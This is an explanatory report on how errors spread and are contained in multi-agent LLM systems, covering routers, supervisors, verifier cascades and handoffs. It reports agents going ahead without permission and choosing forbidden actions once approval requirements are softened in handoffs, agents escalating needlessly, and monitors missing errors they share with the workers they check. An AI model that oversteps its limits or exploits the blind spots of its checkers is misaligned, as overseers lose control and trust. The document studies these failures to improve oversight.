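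An LLM's stated confidence can be useless for judging whether a route is correct. In one of Gupta's set-ups, GPT-4o-mini reported complete confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9 percent of them. A statistical correction can lower the stated figure to match the model's average accuracy, but every ticket still gets the same score, so no threshold can separate good routes from bad. After such corrections, seven of the eight LLM set-ups sent all 1,000 tickets to a person at the 0.80 threshold, and the eighth routed 19. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a study of agents that deliberate together, picking the agent with the highest stated confidence did even worse than picking at random in two tests with Gemma models, by 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points.

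Other signals work better. Gupta found that agreement among several LLM set-ups gave some indication of which answers were right. *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026) combines the gap between a classifier's two highest scores with a measure of how strongly the request's words support the chosen intent. It then uses separate labelled requests to find the threshold that accepts the most requests while keeping the error rate within a set limit.

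LLMs also differ in how readily they ask for help. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes under-escalation, where an agent goes ahead when it should have asked for permission, from over-escalation, where it asks when it clearly could have gone ahead. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, with a hint about how accurate a prediction would be, and let them act or escalate. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half its cases at an accuracy of 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, at 91 percent. Replacing a gatekeeper's model with a cheaper one could therefore send support staff too many cases or, with other models, too few. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7 to 87.1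 percent.

A gatekeeper can handle an uncertain request without sending it to a person. *ComplianceGate* (2026), a router for regulated industries, gives its most restrictive label to any request it classifies with less than 80 percent confidence. That label keeps the data on local machines.

### Going around the supervisor

The fallback can also be the supervisor. In a system that Shu, Das and colleagues at Amazon described in 2024, a fast classifier running on Claude 3 Haiku decides whether one specialist can handle a message alone. If so, the message goes straight to that specialist, and the supervisor can still read the exchange afterwards. If the classifier is unsure, the supervisor handles the message as usual.

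Shu and colleagues tested the classifier on about 100 hand-labelled decisions each for travel booking and mortgages. It was right 90 to 92 percent of the time and switched a conversation to the wrong agent in no more than 3 percent of cases. Each decision took about a third of a second, and the total routing delay was under a second per turn. In their tests of full coordination on the same two subjects, the supervisor spent 13 to 14 seconds per turn communicating with other agents. The models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but any router still trades the supervisor's review of the answer for speed.

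### Letting bad requests in and keeping good ones out

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 2 percent of them are bad, for instance fraudulent or written to manipulate the agents. A filter that catches 95 percent of the 20 bad requests stops 19 and lets one through. If it also blocks 3 percent of the 980 good requests, it turns away about 29 honest customers, so about three in five of the 48 requests it stops are good.

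This filter decides 97 percent of requests correctly, while a filter that blocked nothing would score 98 percent. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a filter when bad requests are rare. NatWest's 98 percent has the same limitation. If its input filter caught 98 percent of bad messages and wrongly stopped 2 percent of good ones, and 2 percent of all messages were bad, half of the messages it stopped would be good.

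The one bad request that gets through can affect every agent that handles it. Blocking a good request affects no other agent, so the error counts as contained if we measure only how many agents it reaches. But the customer still goes without help, and the later agents have no record of the error. Having a person review all 48 blocked requests would recover the 29 good ones and require about one review for every 21 requests received.

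### The wrong worker

Misrouting becomes more common as the number of agents grows. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied an office assistant with 110 agents offering 584 tools. Routing was nearly always right when users named the tool they wanted, but when they only described what they needed, F1 for GPT-5.4 fell from 58 percent with 10 agents to 42 percent with all 110. Two other models declined similarly.

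Many of the wrong choices sent requests meant for specialists to general-purpose agents. When the LLM chose from the full catalogue, these errors made up 19 percent of all choices. Gillespie and Perry reduced that to 4 percent by having a search program first pick the 20 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, and then letting the LLM choose among those. F1 rose by 10 to 11 points. On 1,435 real requests, F1 rose by more, but only to between 44 and 46 percent, and about 40 percent of those requests still reached no suitable tool.

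Choosing an agent first and then one of its tools, as a hierarchy would, performed worse. The first step included a suitable agent 83 percent of the time, and when it didn't, the second step could not correct the mistake.

Some misrouting comes from how agents present themselves. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a contract review in which agents competed for the work partly on their claimed abilities. In 149 of 240 runs (62 percent), the contract went to an agent other than the one with access to the relevant policy. The rate ranged from 17 to 92 percent depending on the model, and removing time pressure reduced it. Reviews in these misrouted runs were also more likely to miss the decisive problem. Only 6 runs went through the whole chain of failures to approval, because later steps stopped the others. Ma and colleagues built the scenario to provoke this failure, so the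 62 percent does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary offices.

### The right to send a request back

A worker that receives a misrouted request may be the first to detect the error, and if it can return the request, the error may go no further. Suppose the gatekeeper misroutes 70 of 1,000 requests, and workers detect and return 60 percent of those. They return 42, leaving 28 errors.

This assumes that all 42 go to the right place the second time. If the gatekeeper misroutes 7 percent of them again and nobody catches those errors, the total is 31. It could well be higher, because the gatekeeper has already misrouted these requests once. Workers may also return requests they should have handled. If they return 2 percent of the 930 correctly routed requests, 19 customers wait longer unnecessarily. A limit on the number of returns, after which the case goes to a person, keeps two agents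 from passing a request back and forth indefinitely.

Software needs a way to tell a returned request from a failed one. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced for messages between agents, marks a task "rejected" if an agent declines it, for example because it is out of scope, and "input-required" if it lacks information. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) adopts both states.

The 60 percent is an assumption, and the nearest measurement is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of calculations in which one instruction was ambiguous. The final result was right 30 percent of the time, or 40 percent when they presented the same calculation as a loan application. The agents could not ask what the instruction meant, so workers that can return a request to the gatekeeper might do better. If workers caught only 30 percent of misrouted requests, 49 of the 70 errors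 would remain.

Retrying is no substitute for returning a request. Chen and colleagues also planted faults, such as false information, in an agent's context, and retrying with the fault still present reproduced the error. A returned request should therefore include a reason, which gives the gatekeeper new information. The right of return also does little to stop general-purpose agents from taking specialists' work, since almost any request looks like one they could handle.

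### The wrong question

A gatekeeper can do the most damage when it rewrites a request before passing it on, which it often does. Suppose a customer asks, "If the repair doesn't work, could I still get my money back?" and the gatekeeper writes, "Customer requests a refund." The billing worker finds the right order, the policy worker correctly confirms that it qualifies, and the shop pays a refund the customer didn't ask for. Checking the request against the order record wouldn't reveal the mistake. Letting workers send requests back to the gatekeeper wouldn't help either, because this request is complete and has gone to the right place.

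Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of error in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked one agent for facts such as the publication years of five books, and had it pass each item to a worker that could search the web. The delegating agent was closer to a supervisor than a gatekeeper, but it rewrote requests in the same way. When GPT-5 was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told the worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the worker correctly answered 2015.

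The agent was adding details from memory. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 76 to 93 percent of the time for older books, but only 4 to 6 percent for books published after its training data ended. On the newer books, GPT-5 answered 91 percent of items correctly when it searched for itself and 60 percent when it had to delegate the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell less, from 90 to 81 percent. Rewriting explains only part of these losses, since the delegating agent also never saw the workers' failed searches.

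An error in a rewritten request can persist even when the worker finds evidence against it. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked the worker for a film. The book appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its answer. The worker had never seen the original question, so it had no reason to prefer the book.

If the gatekeeper passed on the customer's own words along with its summary, later agents could at least notice a difference between the two. The gatekeeper can also show the summary to the customer before anyone acts on it, since in the refund case only the customer knows that the question was hypothetical.

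## What does a supervisor catch, and what happens when the supervisor is wrong?

After the gatekeeper routes the refund request, the supervisor reads each worker's result before another worker can use it, so it may catch the billing worker's wrong date. Usually no agent checks the supervisor's output.

### The supervisor's loop

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, set out the loop of a supervisor that directs research and computation workers in drug discovery. It first sorts requests by difficulty, answering the easiest ones directly and giving slightly harder ones to a single worker. For a complex request, it goes through these steps:

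1. It plans the fewest steps that should do the job, up to a fixed limit.
2. It delegates the next step to a worker and includes the results of earlier steps.
3. It reads the worker's result.
4. It checks the results so far against the original request and the remaining steps, and decides whether to stop early, continue or replan.
5. If it replans, it updates the plan with new steps and carries on.
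6. At the end, it combines the results into one answer.

The check in step 4 mainly tests whether the work is complete. Mozi's supervisor replans when a step fails or returns too little information. "Purchased 4 September" fully answers the question the billing worker received, so it would probably pass. The check is also just another prompt to the supervisor, so the agent that wrote the plan also judges its progress.

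Cao and colleagues write that the design can "completely mitigate error accumulation", but they did not plant errors or measure how far any error spread. Their case studies do show the system recovering from failures that software can detect. In a search for a sepsis drug, several candidate molecules crashed the program that estimates how well they bind to their target. The system ranked those molecules lower and continued with the others. A misread date causes no crash, so this kind of recovery would not help in the refund customer's case.

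### What isolation blocks

Each worker in Mozi has its own instructions and context window. Workers communicate only through the supervisor, so one worker's error cannot spread directly to another. Xie and colleagues call such a supervisor a "cut-set", a graph theory term for a set of points whose removal disconnects a network.

A supervisor can still pass on a claim that it has not adopted. Mozi's supervisor routinely gives each worker the earlier results, so in a refund system built this way, the wrong date would reach the policy worker at the next step.

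Isolation keeps out the rest of the billing worker's context, including abandoned ideas and raw tool results. This isn't always an advantage, because a policy worker that sees only "4 September" can't check that date against the raw order record, which shows 09/04/2026.

### Errors that start at the hub

Xie and colleagues tested how much a false claim's starting point matters in two star-shaped frameworks. They planted the claim in either the hub's instructions or a worker's and measured the infection rate.

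| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

Downward transmission was complete in both frameworks, and upward transmission was weak. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the hub's central position. Position is probably only part of the explanation, because their spread equation accounts for it and still predicts little more than a delay. Workers may also treat the supervisor's message as an instruction or as the facts of the task, while the supervisor treats a worker's message as a report that it can summarise, question or leave out.

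The worker figures are surprisingly low. If the rates are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, one infected agent in a team of four would make 25 percent, so in many runs even the worker with the planted claim did not use it. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it, so some of the apparent containment may come from workers staying idle.

We also shouldn't assume that only 10 to 16 percent of workers' errors get past a supervisor. The planted claim was a notice about a data source, which the supervisor had no particular reason to ask a worker about. But the supervisor specifically asked the billing worker for the purchase date, and may have no other source for it. Errors in facts like this probably get past the supervisor much more often, as when GPT-5 repeated a worker's wrong guess in the tests by Stojanovska and colleagues.

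As in the tests of six frameworks, planting the claim in an agent's own instructions probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake. Even so, workers receive a supervisor's mistake as part of their task and often lack the information to question it.

A star shape does not guarantee a particular level of containment either. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues planted more persuasive false claims in messages. The claims reached the final output in 98 to 100 percent of LangGraph runs, but only 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI runs.

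### How much can checking achieve?

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple model of a supervisor's checks. Suppose *n* workers do separate parts of a job, each part is wrong with probability *p*, and the job fails if any wrong part reaches the final result. Without checks, all the parts are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Now let the supervisor catch each error with probability *d*, the detection rate. A part is wrong and stays wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so

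P(failure) = 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ

The formula leaves out the supervisor's own mistakes, such as a bad plan or a slip in combining the results. If it independently spoils a share *s* of jobs, the chance of success must also be multiplied by 1 − *s*. For four workers that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the results are:

| Supervisor | Detection rate | Wrong parts that survive | Jobs that fail |
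|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Catches three errors in four | 75% | 2.5% | 10% |
| The same, but spoils 5% of jobs itself | 75% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Shares 60% of the workers' blind spots, makes no errors of its own | 30% | 7% | 25% |
| Shares the blind spots and spoils 5% of jobs | 30% | 7% | 29% |

A supervisor that spoils 5 percent of jobs breaks even once it catches about 12 percent of the workers' errors. Even if it caught all of them, at least 5 percent of jobs would still fail, because nothing in this arrangement checks the supervisor.

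In the blind-spot rows, 60 percent of the workers' errors are ones the supervisor would also make, so it misses them. The supervisor catches 75 percent of the remaining 40 percent, which is 30 percent of all errors. Compared with no checks, it now prevents 9 failures per 100 jobs instead of 25.

Banu also expresses the problem as a correlation. If *q* is the supervisor's miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between worker errors and supervisor misses, then

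P(error and miss) = *pq* + ρ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.25, the blind-spot case corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. The highest correlation these rates allow is about 0.58, at which the supervisor catches nothing. A correlation well below 1 can therefore greatly reduce what the supervisor catches.

The model also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same jobs, fewer jobs fail overall. In the extreme case, where all four always fail together, 10 percent of unchecked jobs fail instead of 34 percent. But the supervisor can then no longer use disagreement between workers as a warning sign.

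Finally, the model assumes that detecting an error removes it, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some reason to doubt. Nearly all of its 95 failed runs came from teams with an orchestrator or manager. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong in 31 percent of runs, yet no response removed the error. These figures suggest that supervisors often fail to use evidence they could have had, but they do not give a detection rate, because a collection of failures leaves out most cases in which a supervisor fixed a mistake in time.

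Banu compares the model with published benchmark results in which errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. The model also predicts that errors grow more in teams of independent agents. Banu warns against calculating a detection rate from these figures, because they are averages over very different tasks.

### Do supervisors and workers make the same mistakes?

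Language models seem to make the same mistakes far more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or shared an architecture, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

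Later tests also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

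Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option may mislead any model. Even so, a supervisor may choose the same wrong option and miss the error.

Studies of models as judges come closer to what a supervisor does than studies of whether models give the same wrong answers, because a judge has to notice another model's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judge models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version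 of the test, with 41 percent against the Llama model's 51 percent.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models and measured how much accuracy improved when a system kept only the answers a verifier accepted. Verifiers from a different model family helped most, and models checking their own answers helped least. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family.

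*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each verifier worked in a fresh context and did not know which model had written the answer. The verifiers accepted 71 percent of wrong answers. A verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself, after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 percent of the time.

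Small models find medical images hard, so a strong supervisor checking an order record should do much better than this. But a 60 percent share of common blind spots seems plausible for a supervisor that runs on the same model as its workers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a test of 14 open models in which 64.5 percent of the models' own errors remained after self-checking. The models caught the same errors when the text came from outside, which suggests that some blind spots depend on context as well as on what the model knows.

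### When the supervisor rejects good work

A supervisor can also reject correct results, which Banu's formula does not account for. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes this problem in a system where agents search for proofs of open mathematical problems. The system accepted a result only if every check passed, and it counted a fault in the checking process as a rejection, so it could reject correct work. It also stored its verifier's wrong verdicts as memory for later attempts. The paper compares this to an attacker poisoning an agent's memory, except that the system poisoned its own memory.

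In the refund system, a supervisor that wrongly rejects 9 April would send the billing worker back to look for another date. If the supervisor's message also puts the purchase in September, the worker may well replace its correct report with a false one that matches.

Sometimes the supervisor stops working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four workers. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had mostly blamed another agent.

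### Would a different model help?

One remedy is to run the supervisor on a different model from the workers. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7 percent.

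The gain may come partly from using a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the model that wrote the material. Song planted the errors, so the test can't show whether Opus overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which is where a different model should help most.

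A supervisor needs to be strong as well as different from the workers it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 struggled to find errors in the work of two stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Putting a cheap supervisor over expensive workers could therefore save money but let their errors through. But Kim and colleagues found that strong models have the most errors in common, so a developer cannot fully have both strength and independence.

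Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to choose pairs of models. They compressed the two models' texts together, as a file-compression program would, to measure how many patterns the texts share. Among 703 pairs, the least similar fifth had about half as much error overlap beyond chance as the most similar fifth (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no bearing on the overlap. The overall relationship between pattern difference and error overlap is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls, and even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. If the shop has enough labelled past cases, measuring error overlap on those would probably be more useful.

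### Should the planner also be the judge?

Mozi's supervisor judges its own plan, but a developer could give that job to a separate agent. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons this can help even if both agents run on the same model. A separate judge can focus on particular claims, compare several attempts, use checks learned from past failures, and look up evidence the first agent didn't consult.

A fresh context alone seems to improve reviews little. In Song's experiment, reviews scored 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent in the original session on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The difference was not statistically significant. Song also cites an earlier study in which repeated rounds of review raised false alarms by 62 percent without finding more errors.

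Jin and colleagues had more success by changing the question. They found a visible detail in the image that would distinguish an accepted answer from a rival one. A fresh copy of the model then reported on that detail without seeing either answer. This reversed 23.9 percent of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1 percent of the correct ones, so it works best where wrong acceptances are common or especially harmful.

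If a judge decides whether the customer qualifies for the refund by reading the workers' three messages, it will probably agree with them. It would do better to look up the card payment and report its date without knowing what the billing worker found, because that evidence does not depend on reading 09/04/2026 correctly.

### What does another supervisor add?

A second supervisor above the first at least has a chance to notice the first one's own mistakes. For errors that both supervisors overlook, Han shows that extra layers have a limit. If a share *r* of results is right to begin with, and the checkers never catch a share *b* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted results that are right can never exceed

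*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)*b*]

This assumes the checkers never reject a correct result. With *r* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.60, the limit is about 94 percent, however many supervisors read the result.

Errors that survive one check are also harder to catch at the next, because the first check has already removed the easy ones. In one of Han's calculations, half the answers start out wrong and each check misses 30 percent of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, five of them would leave 0.24 percent of the accepted answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, 4.7 percent would be wrong, about 20 times as many. These numbers come from a formula, not from running agents, but they show how far off an estimate can be when a developer measures one check and assumes the others are independent of it.

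For the earlier job with four workers and shared blind spots, Banu's formula lets us compare adding supervisors with adding a different kind of check. The figures leave out the supervisors' own errors and assume that the system repairs every error it catches.

| Added after the first supervisor | Jobs that fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| A second supervisor with the same blind spots | 23% |
| Any number of such supervisors | 22% or more |
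| A check that catches half of the remaining errors of every kind | 13% |

Extra layers can make the results worse if they reject correct work. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. A single check helps, but after enough of them nearly every remaining answer is wrong, because some wrong answers pass every check and hardly any correct ones do.

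### Checks from outside the model

Ordinary software is the most promising source of a different kind of check. A program that compares the purchase date with the card payment does not share a language model's habits of reading dates. *DIANOIA* (2026) argues that when reviewers built on one model can see the result of running a program, their remaining disagreements come mostly from interpreting that result and less from shared biases. The paper assumes this in its mathematical model and does not measure it. The assumption is most plausible where the program settles the question completely, for instance by running a full set of tests on code.

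A software check that runs immediately before the payment covers mistakes by either agent, while one that runs between the billing worker and the supervisor cannot catch a date that the supervisor later copies wrongly.

People can catch errors that nobody has written a program to detect. Mozi pauses at certain points, such as before it finalises a list of candidate molecules, so that an expert can approve the results, reject them, correct a setting or return to an earlier stage. In a search for a Parkinson's drug, an expert overruled the system's prediction of where a molecule should bind and supplied a known compound as a reference.

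Such pauses happen whether or not the supervisor is uncertain. A supervisor that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not escalate an error it shares with its workers, because it detects no problem. The shop could instead send every refund above a certain amount to an employee. The employee would need to see the original order record, since the agents' messages all give the date as 4 September.

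## What must a handoff carry, and what gets lost in it?

An error is easier to contain if each handoff includes enough information for the receiving agent to question what it is told. Like an employee reviewing a large refund, the agent can catch a wrong order date only if it also receives the order record, or at least the date in that record.

### Passing on control or a task

In most agent toolkits, a handoff is a tool call. The sending model requests a function with a name such as "transfer to refund agent", and the surrounding software starts the other agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, in the Agents SDK documentation, describes this method for cases where the sender gives up control. When a supervisor delegates a task, its model makes a similar call, but the software waits for the worker to finish and returns the worker's answer to the supervisor as the tool's result.

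Delegation can lose information twice, when the supervisor describes the task and when the worker reports what it found, whereas a transfer of control can lose it only once, on the way to the receiver. LangChain's *Subagents* warns that workers often do the research but leave the results out of their final message, which is the only part the supervisor sees. If the billing worker looked up the order and finished with "Order found", the supervisor would not receive the purchase date.

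In LangGraph, LangChain's toolkit for connecting agents, a variable in the system's state records which agent is active, and a handoff tool changes that variable. The developer must decide which messages to pass to the next agent. According to LangChain, these must include the tool call that triggered the handoff and a reply to it, because a model that receives a call without a result may produce errors.

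Agents that belong to different companies usually can't read each other's records. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets them cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. This protects trade secrets, but the receiver depends entirely on what the sender includes in the message.

### Four ways to pass information

The supervisor can tell the policy worker about the purchase in several ways:

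| Method | What the policy worker receives | Can it notice the misread date? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All messages and tool results so far, including the order record | Yes, if it looks back at the record |
| Free summary | "The customer bought a kettle on 4 September and wants a refund" | No |
| Typed fields | Purchase date: 2026-09-04 | Only if another field holds the date as recorded |
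| Reference to a stored file | The order number and permission to open the record | Yes, if it opens the record |

Toolkits differ in what they pass by default. OpenAI's toolkit passes the entire conversation history unless the developer adds a filter. One ready-made filter removes tool calls. In the refund case, it would probably remove the order record but keep the billing worker's "4 September", which came from that record. LangChain advises against passing on a worker's whole conversation, because irrelevant reasoning can confuse the receiver and uses extra tokens. It suggests adding a summary if the receiver needs more context. In LangChain's older tutorial, the supervisor could also write a task description, and the worker then received only that description.

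One message can combine these methods. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each part of an A2A message can hold text, raw file content, a link or structured data. A shop could therefore send the date as a typed field, the complaint as text and the order record as a link. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* also lists an optional field for identifying earlier tasks by number to provide context.

### Does a full transcript help?

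A transcript preserves the most evidence, but it also preserves the sender's mistakes. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model takes over a programming task from another partway through. The study used 500 real software problems with automatic tests, and paired a cheaper, weaker model with a stronger one from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol). The second model always inherited the files the first had edited, but the study varied how much information it received about the work that led to those edits.

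| What the new model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the new model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| No transcript or summary | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *Weak model alone* | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
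| *Strong model alone* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The figures are shares of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points. The models' solo scores differ between the two directions because each comparison includes only problems the first model had not finished by the switch.

Strong models did best when they saw none of the weak model's reasoning, while weak models did better when they saw some of the strong model's. For the GPT pair, removing the weak model's transcript raised the strong model's score by 12 points. A strong model may follow a weak one's mistaken reasoning if it can read it, although Ganz and colleagues did not measure this directly. The differences between a transcript and a summary were small, and each set-up ran only once per problem, so it is hard to say which works better.

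A long transcript also costs money each time the model reads it. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full transcript, a problem cost $1.61 on average, compared with $0.72 if Opus had done all the work. Throwing away Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more problems. With the GPT pair, taking over was cheaper than using the strong model throughout, at $0.36 compared with $0.47. Leaving the transcript out can add work, though. Weak models that took over without one needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as those with a summary from the first model, probably because they had to repeat some of the work.

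These results support sending a short account to a more capable agent and a fuller one to a less capable one, at least in programming. A programming agent can rerun the tests and inspect the code, so it can manage without the history. But a policy worker with no access to the order database can't recover the purchase date if the handoff omits it. In a separate test with web searches, the strong GPT model closed 96 percent of the gap between the two models when it received the weak model's full transcript. Evidence that took many searches to find is presumably more worth keeping than a failed repair.

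### Losing a field name

Summaries can lose details that have to be exact. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build AI agents for business tasks such as reviewing contracts. In the paper's own test system, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user and then delegated the coding to a second agent, which saw only the instructions the orchestrator wrote for it. The finished program had to read attached documents from a field named "file_data". The orchestrator's own instructions included this name.

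In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the orchestrator never passed the name on. When Claude Opus 4.8 built a contract reviewer, for example, it told the coding agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three plausible names, all wrong, and the finished program never received the contract. In another build, the orchestrator mentioned "file data" and the program scored 0.50 instead of 0.37.

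Among contract-reviewing builds, those that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, which probably explains part of the gap. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each had 18 builds that involved attachments and never lost it, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in ordinary programming tools, where the agent that read the interface description also wrote the code. None of those programs failed to read its attachments.

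The 9.9 percent is a lower limit on what the handoffs lost, because a script can search for a missing field name but can't easily detect whether the orchestrator left out a business rule or one of the user's answers. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the interface description as a file. This should prevent the loss they measured, because no model would need to put the field names into its own words.

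### When a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can also mention every relevant fact and still lose a clear instruction. Suppose the policy worker says that the shop must not pay a refund until an employee has approved it. The supervisor tells the billing worker, "Employee approval is still outstanding, but should be a formality." The billing worker receives the fact that approval is missing, but no clear instruction to wait for it.

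Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of loss. They call a condition that must be met before an action a blocker, and describe it with four fields:

- the stop status, which indicates that the action may not go ahead yet
- the prerequisite, such as a missing approval
- the authority, meaning who can resolve the matter
- the fallback, a permitted action to take in the meantime

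The experiments used office tasks such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. In each episode, a reviewer with full information identified what was blocking the task. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model, the executor, chose an action from a fixed list. The executor could read the handoff but not the company's full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model set-ups. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all of them, so any later failure came from the handoff or the executor.

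Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff weakened it, left it out or dropped fields needed to act on it. They separately counted how often the executor chose a forbidden action.

| Type of handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Missing approval left for a later agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
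| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Earlier case used as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Emphasis on agreement among agents | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Deadline placed before the blocker | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Summarised in a format that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Summaries written over several steps deactivated the most blockers, nearly all of them, but handoffs that left the approval to a later agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A vague summary may leave an executor cautious, whereas a note that someone will handle the approval later gives it a reason to proceed.

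Summarising while keeping the fields, which Sun and colleagues call schema-preserving compression, worked much better. It had a 27.8 percent deactivation rate and led to no forbidden actions. The summaries most often left out who could resolve the problem, which was missing in 22 percent of cases, while the stop status was missing in about 10 percent. The 22 percent figure is uncertain, because a panel of five AI judges agreed with the automatic scoring of that field only 65 percent of the time.

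These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs lose a blocker. Sun and colleagues deliberately created conditions that put the blocker at risk, and they had one model simulate all the steps of a multi-step summary in a single response. They also told the executor to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats. An executor with more cautious instructions would presumably have done better. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main experiment, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 43 to 58 percent of its episodes, depending on whether it reasoned before answering.

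The pattern recurred when Sun and colleagues rebuilt the process in AutoGen and LangGraph, with eight episodes of each kind per framework. After summaries over several steps, the executor chose a forbidden action in six episodes in AutoGen and seven in LangGraph, but it chose none in either framework when the summary kept the fields.

### Repairing the handoff

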